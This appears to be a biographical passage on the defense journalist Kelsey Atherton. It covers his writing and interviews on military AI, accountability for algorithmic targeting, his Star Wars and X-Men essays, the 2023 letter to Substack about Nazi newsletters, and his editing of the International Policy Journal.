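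Friendly fire has continued, though not always because of automation. On 1 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three American F-15E jets during an Iranian attack, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. Later reports, which the military had not confirmed, blamed a Kuwaiti fighter pilot responding to Iranian drones, according to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. If those reports are right, a human pilot made much the same mistake as the Patriot's computer.

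### Generative AI and command decisions

On 10 August 2023 the Pentagon announced a task force on generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request. In *The Military's Recruitment of AI Has Already Begun*, an article for The Daily Beast, Atherton used two new academic papers to consider what such tools could do for an army.

The more hopeful paper, by Niraj Kushwaha and Edward Lee, modeled how violence spreads. They divided records of political violence in Africa from 1997 to 2019 by place and time, and traced how one clash led to others nearby, much as an avalanche grows. In Nigeria, for example, the model linked attacks by the militant group Boko Haram, which displaced herders, to later fighting at the edges of the group's territory. Atherton thought a government might use such a model to anticipate an insurgency's next attacks, but only after the fighting had produced some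 data.

Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen argued that AI could not do a commander's job. In chess, every piece is visible and the rules are fixed, so a program can calculate which moves tend to win, but a commander sees only part of the battlefield and has to guess what explains it. Atherton agreed, writing that AI might be incapable of fighting any war but the last one, though he expected it to be useful where the rules are clear, as when the Aegis system defends a ship.

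Neither paper was about generative AI, so readers learned little from the article about the task force's actual subject. Atherton went further than Hunter and Bowen, who were writing about "narrow" AI, by concluding that better algorithms and more computing power could not solve the problem. His conclusion looks too strong now that general-purpose models handle many tasks that have no fixed rules, although success at those tasks doesn't prove that the models would make good judgments in war.

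The military uses AI for more than maintenance and paperwork. In The Foreign Service Journal's 2026 interview *At the Intersection of AI and Foreign Policy*, Atherton cited a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command was using Anthropic's AI model Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. The military also arranged to use xAI's chatbot Grok on classified systems despite officials' concerns about its security, according to Dispatches' commentary *AI and Its Discontents*.

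### Atherton's stated views on AI risk

Atherton has been more direct in interviews than in his articles. In 2021 he told Flash Forward that if a weapon makes violence seem less risky, commanders and politicians may be more likely to encourage it. He had passed over this objection in his 2013 article on the "drone memo." It also complicates his advice to let machines take the risks. Robots that can wait may kill fewer people by mistake, but governments may start more fights if they risk only robots. He said that errors matter, but that the deeper problem is that such weapons are "fundamentally in service of war."

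He has also worried about who answers for a machine's mistakes. The introduction to *The Wars Over the Horizon*, a New Lines podcast interview with him, includes a line that is apparently his: "It's very hard to court-martial an algorithm." In 2026 he told The Foreign Service Journal that AI can become a "permission structure" for killing, in which software generates the targets and no one is accountable for them. His example was Lavender, an Israeli system that, according to +972 Magazine, marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Israel's military denied having a kill list.

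In the same interview, he discussed Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had labeled the company a "supply chain risk." Anthropic had asked the military not to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Atherton thought the company was protecting its reputation and avoiding blame for war crimes at least as much as acting on principle, though he offered this as his own reading and gave no inside evidence. He did not oppose all military AI. The most compelling use he had seen was predicting where ships would rust, which he called "profoundly boring."

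Web searches found no statement by Atherton on catastrophic risk from general AI or on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The risks he describes come from people who trust software too much or use it to avoid responsibility.

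## Newsletters, commentary and the International Policy Journal

In the summer of 2012, before he had a job covering defense and some months before his first Popular Science stories, Atherton founded and began editing Grand Blog Tarkin, a group blog on political science fiction and international security. He named it after Grand Moff Tarkin, the governor in *Star Wars* who commands the Death Star, a space station that can destroy a planet. The blog has been dormant since 2017, but Atherton has continued to refer to the character.

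Atherton wrote a chapter on the "Tarkin Doctrine" for *Strategy Strikes Back* (2018), a University of Nebraska Press collection that uses Star Wars to explain modern conflict. The doctrine first appeared in a 1991 supplement to a role-playing game. *Tarkin, Revisited*, his later newsletter essay, summarizes it as governing through military districts, ruling by fear, and relying on fear of the Death Star to make each world put down its own rebels. He called the station "a weapon of counter-insurgency," an apt description because it targets the Empire's own subjects rather than a rival power.

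*When the world's at stake*, a review in War on the Rocks, called the chapter the best in the book. Atherton never mentioned the war on terror or any current weapon, but the review found the parallels obvious. Leaving them unstated also meant he didn't have to defend them. American commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan did struggle to control places they could not fully occupy, but their counterinsurgency manual told them to protect the population, which is nearly the opposite of ruling by fear. Atherton reprinted the chapter in December 2022 as *The Tarkin Doctrine*, explaining that the television series *Andor* had him thinking about Imperial decision-making again.

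### Fellow Travelers and Critical State

In 2018, Atherton and friends started Fellow Travelers, a volunteer blog about foreign policy. *Left Foreign Policy with Kelsey Atherton*, a Foreign Exchanges podcast interview from 14 August 2018, introduced the blog as an attempt to get people talking about a left-wing foreign policy. It also covered the drone explosion in Caracas, which Atherton had written about for C4ISRNET a week earlier.

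The blog's volunteers wanted more people to have a say in foreign policy. According to *Our Publications*, an online reading list, Sam Ratner introduced a series in February 2020 called "Policy from the People," in which activists from across the progressive movement would discuss how foreign policy figured in their work. The blog also commissioned policy briefs and collected them in a briefing book for progressive members of Congress. The blog was small and had to raise money online to publish and distribute the book. It is unclear whether any member of Congress used it.

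Atherton discussed the book with Andrew Leber of Harvard's government department in the Foreign Exchanges episode *Fellow Travelers and Killer Robots, with Kelsey Atherton and Andrew Leber*. The episode is undated, but it covers what the host called "somewhat sketchy" reports of autonomous drones targeting fighters in Libya. Those reports drew wide attention in spring 2021, so the project probably continued a little past 2020, although Atherton dates it from 2018 to 2020. He and the host also discussed the spread of fairly cheap, mid-sized military drones, which Atherton called "the Honda Civic of drones."

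In his column for Critical State, Atherton reported research on conflict, usually covering one subject in two installments. The World lists 60 columns; if they ran weekly, the first appeared around the start of 2022. Their photographs include supporters of a coup leader in Burkina Faso, soldiers in eastern Congo, refugees from the partition of India and a memorial to migrants who died in a truck in Texas, but hardly any show a drone or a robot. For more than a year he wrote regularly in the column about why people fight, after most of a decade writing mainly about weapons.

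### Machines in Wars of Future Past

Atherton used his newsletter for judgments that his magazine stories had little room for. His 2021 Popular Science article on the MQ-25A Stingray covered about 15 years of the refueling drone's development in some 1,500 words. In the newsletter, he called the Stingray "a robotic facilitator of human-authored harm," writing that it would not attack anyone itself but would let fighter jets reach targets hundreds of miles farther away.

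While researching the Stingray, he had found "Air War: California AD 2043," a four-page foldout that the aviation journalist Bill Sweetman wrote for Popular Science in November 2003. In Sweetman's story, Californians angry about taxes vote to secede. Rebels in the National Guard seize bases around Los Angeles, along with lasers, hypersonic missiles and drones. The fighting stops within 72 hours, and the rebels formally surrender a day later.

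Atherton thought the foldout succeeded in showing how new aircraft might fight over a city, but he objected that it included almost nothing about why the war happened or what it would be like to live through. He called it "a war story whose politics are an absence of politics." The foldout had appeared eight months after the invasion of Iraq. American forces had since shown that they could hit what they aimed at, but he argued that they were much worse at working out which people, buildings or vehicles to hit to defeat an insurgency. He believed that air forces tell Congress stories of quick victory to get money for equipment.

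A foldout in a science magazine is easy to criticize this way, and Atherton had written some war fiction himself. His 2018 article on killer robots opens with an imagined border gunfight, but that scene is about a machine's mistake and its political consequences, which he found missing from Sweetman's war.

Two newsletter essays from 2023 deal with robots more directly. Atherton described the subject of "Sensing Our Way In The World" (20 April) as war robots and "a holistic view of perceiving machines." "Sentinels" (30 June) is about the giant robots that hunt mutants, people born with unusual powers, in the 1992 *X-Men* cartoon.

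The Sentinels find their first target, a teenager named Jubilee, because her foster father has entered her in a government registry of mutants. Atherton took this to mean the robots are one part of a larger system of control. The heroes seem to agree, since they try to destroy the registry's records before they destroy the robots. But he thought the cartoon put too little blame on people. The robots do most of the persecuting, the police are harmless at worst, and the cartoon shows little of what governments do to mutants, apart from one openly tyrannical state.

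He saw the same evasion in real military technology. He wrote that blaming the machine makes its errors look like "improper engineering," when the problem is that people cannot use such a machine responsibly. The registry supports this argument more strongly than he spelled out, because a Sentinel that never misidentified a mutant would be more dangerous than a faulty one. Engineers could not fix the problem by making it more accurate.

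Atherton concluded the essay with a much broader claim, that everyone should see all autonomous technology, and armed autonomous technology above all, as just as absurd as the Sentinels. A robot built for persecution is wrong whatever its error rate, but that is little reason to object to a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The conclusion also fits poorly with his Brookings study from the year before, which recommended tougher testing before the military buys AI systems. Testing could save lives whether or not the conclusion is right, but it would not make a weapon acceptable if no one can use it responsibly.

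The essay does not explain why responsible use is impossible. The New Lines interview from late 2021 comes closer. Just before the line about court-martialing an algorithm, the speaker, apparently Atherton, says that 19-year-olds with a few months of training do much of the work of war and make errors all the time, but people understand what those errors look like and armies have procedures for dealing with them. Trying the commander who launched the weapon instead would work if he had been reckless, but it is hard to convict someone for a mistake that neither he nor the weapon's designers could have predicted.

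### The letter to Substack

Atherton was uneasy about Substack, which hosts his newsletter, long before he stopped charging subscribers. In 2021, when the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was leading a new investment in Substack, he reminded subscribers that the company kept 10 percent of what they paid. Some of that money went to writers Substack had chosen to pay in advance, and Atherton said he could not fault anyone who canceled over this. He kept offering paid subscriptions but did not want to put any of his writing permanently behind a paywall.

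Atherton also disliked how newsletters cut writers off from one another. In *February And The Robot Boozehounds of Gimmick Marketing*, he warned that newsletters risk "divorcing beats from context," and he valued Discontents, a collective newsletter he regularly contributed to.

On 14 December 2023, Atherton and other writers each published a joint letter to Substack's founders in their own newsletters. *Substackers Against Nazis*, which Atherton had helped draft, asked why the company was hosting Nazi newsletters and making money from them. It drew on an article in The Atlantic by Jonathan M. Katz, who had found white-nationalist newsletters with thousands of subscribers, many of them taking payments. The founders had defended a "hands-off approach" to moderation. The writers replied that Substack already removed spam and newsletters by sex workers, so it was choosing what to allow. They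 asked for a public explanation but did not directly demand a ban. Each would decide whether to stay after hearing the explanation.

According to the Free Speech Project's *Substack decision to remove Nazi accounts leads to outcry over censorship*, 247 writers sent the letter. A week later, co-founder Hamish McKenzie replied that the company didn't like Nazis either, but he stood by its approach. Substack later removed several publications that the technology newsletter Platformer had reported. It left its written policy unchanged and would not search for other such publications, according to Platformer's *Substack says it will remove Nazi publications from the platform*.

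In July 2025 Atherton told subscribers that he could not say Substack had been responsive. That is a little harsh, since the company had answered within a week and removed some newsletters, though it had conceded very little. Most of his fellow signatories had moved elsewhere or given up newsletters. He had paused all payments indefinitely, and he admitted that the timing was "pretty convenient" because he had just taken a salaried job at CIP. But he stayed on Substack, and in the same message he invited readers to subscribe to a new IPJ newsletter there.

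### The International Policy Journal

The IPJ's Substack edition began in February 2025 with a test post from the archive. Since March, it has carried new articles at the same time as they appear elsewhere. The edition is free, so Substack earns no commission on it, although it still brings readers to Substack. Atherton promised subscribers "smart essays and some original reporting" on what a better foreign policy would look like.

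The Center for International Policy says the International Policy Journal (IPJ) should give "change makers across the globe" the ideas they need to advance a progressive foreign policy. It describes the journal as "solutions-forward," meaning that it wants proposals as well as criticism. On Substack, the journal calls its writers "progressive internationalists." Fellow Travelers had much the same purpose when it commissioned briefs for members of Congress, which helps explain why Atherton considers the IPJ its successor. The IPJ pays contributors what Atherton calls "a fair rate," which should let a wider range of people afford to write for it, especially freelancers who, like Atherton before 2023, live on what they sell.

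Some IPJ contributors work at CIP, including Janet Abou-Elias, a research fellow who studies arms sales and emerging technology. She also co-founded Women for Weapons Trade Transparency, which CIP lists among its programs. The journal's editor therefore has to judge his colleagues' work, which is harder to reject than a stranger's.

The Center for International Policy (CIP) describes itself as a progressive center for "research, education, and advocacy" that works toward a "more peaceful, just, and sustainable" American foreign policy. It promises analysis based on evidence and also convenes a coalition that campaigns on arms sales. At C4ISRNET, Atherton could report which companies sold defenses against drones without asking whether the United States should export them. At CIP, an editor starts with whether the United States should export them, and the organization has already said which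 kind of answer it favors. Readers can check the facts in an IPJ article about an arms sale, but they will probably find the best case for the sale elsewhere.

C4ISRNET also had a point of view, since its readers worked in the defense business, but CIP states its aims openly. The change was smaller for Atherton than for a reporter who had kept his politics private, because he had been publishing progressive arguments since 2018. His job does make it harder to tell what he thinks, because an IPJ article gives its author's views, and his decision to publish it shows only that he found the argument worth reading. Work under his own byline, including his writing for MSNBC, is better evidence of his views.

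An editor with declared aims can still correct his own side. Atherton did this as a reporter when he took the Trinity survivors' case seriously but corrected their group's claim about plutonium.
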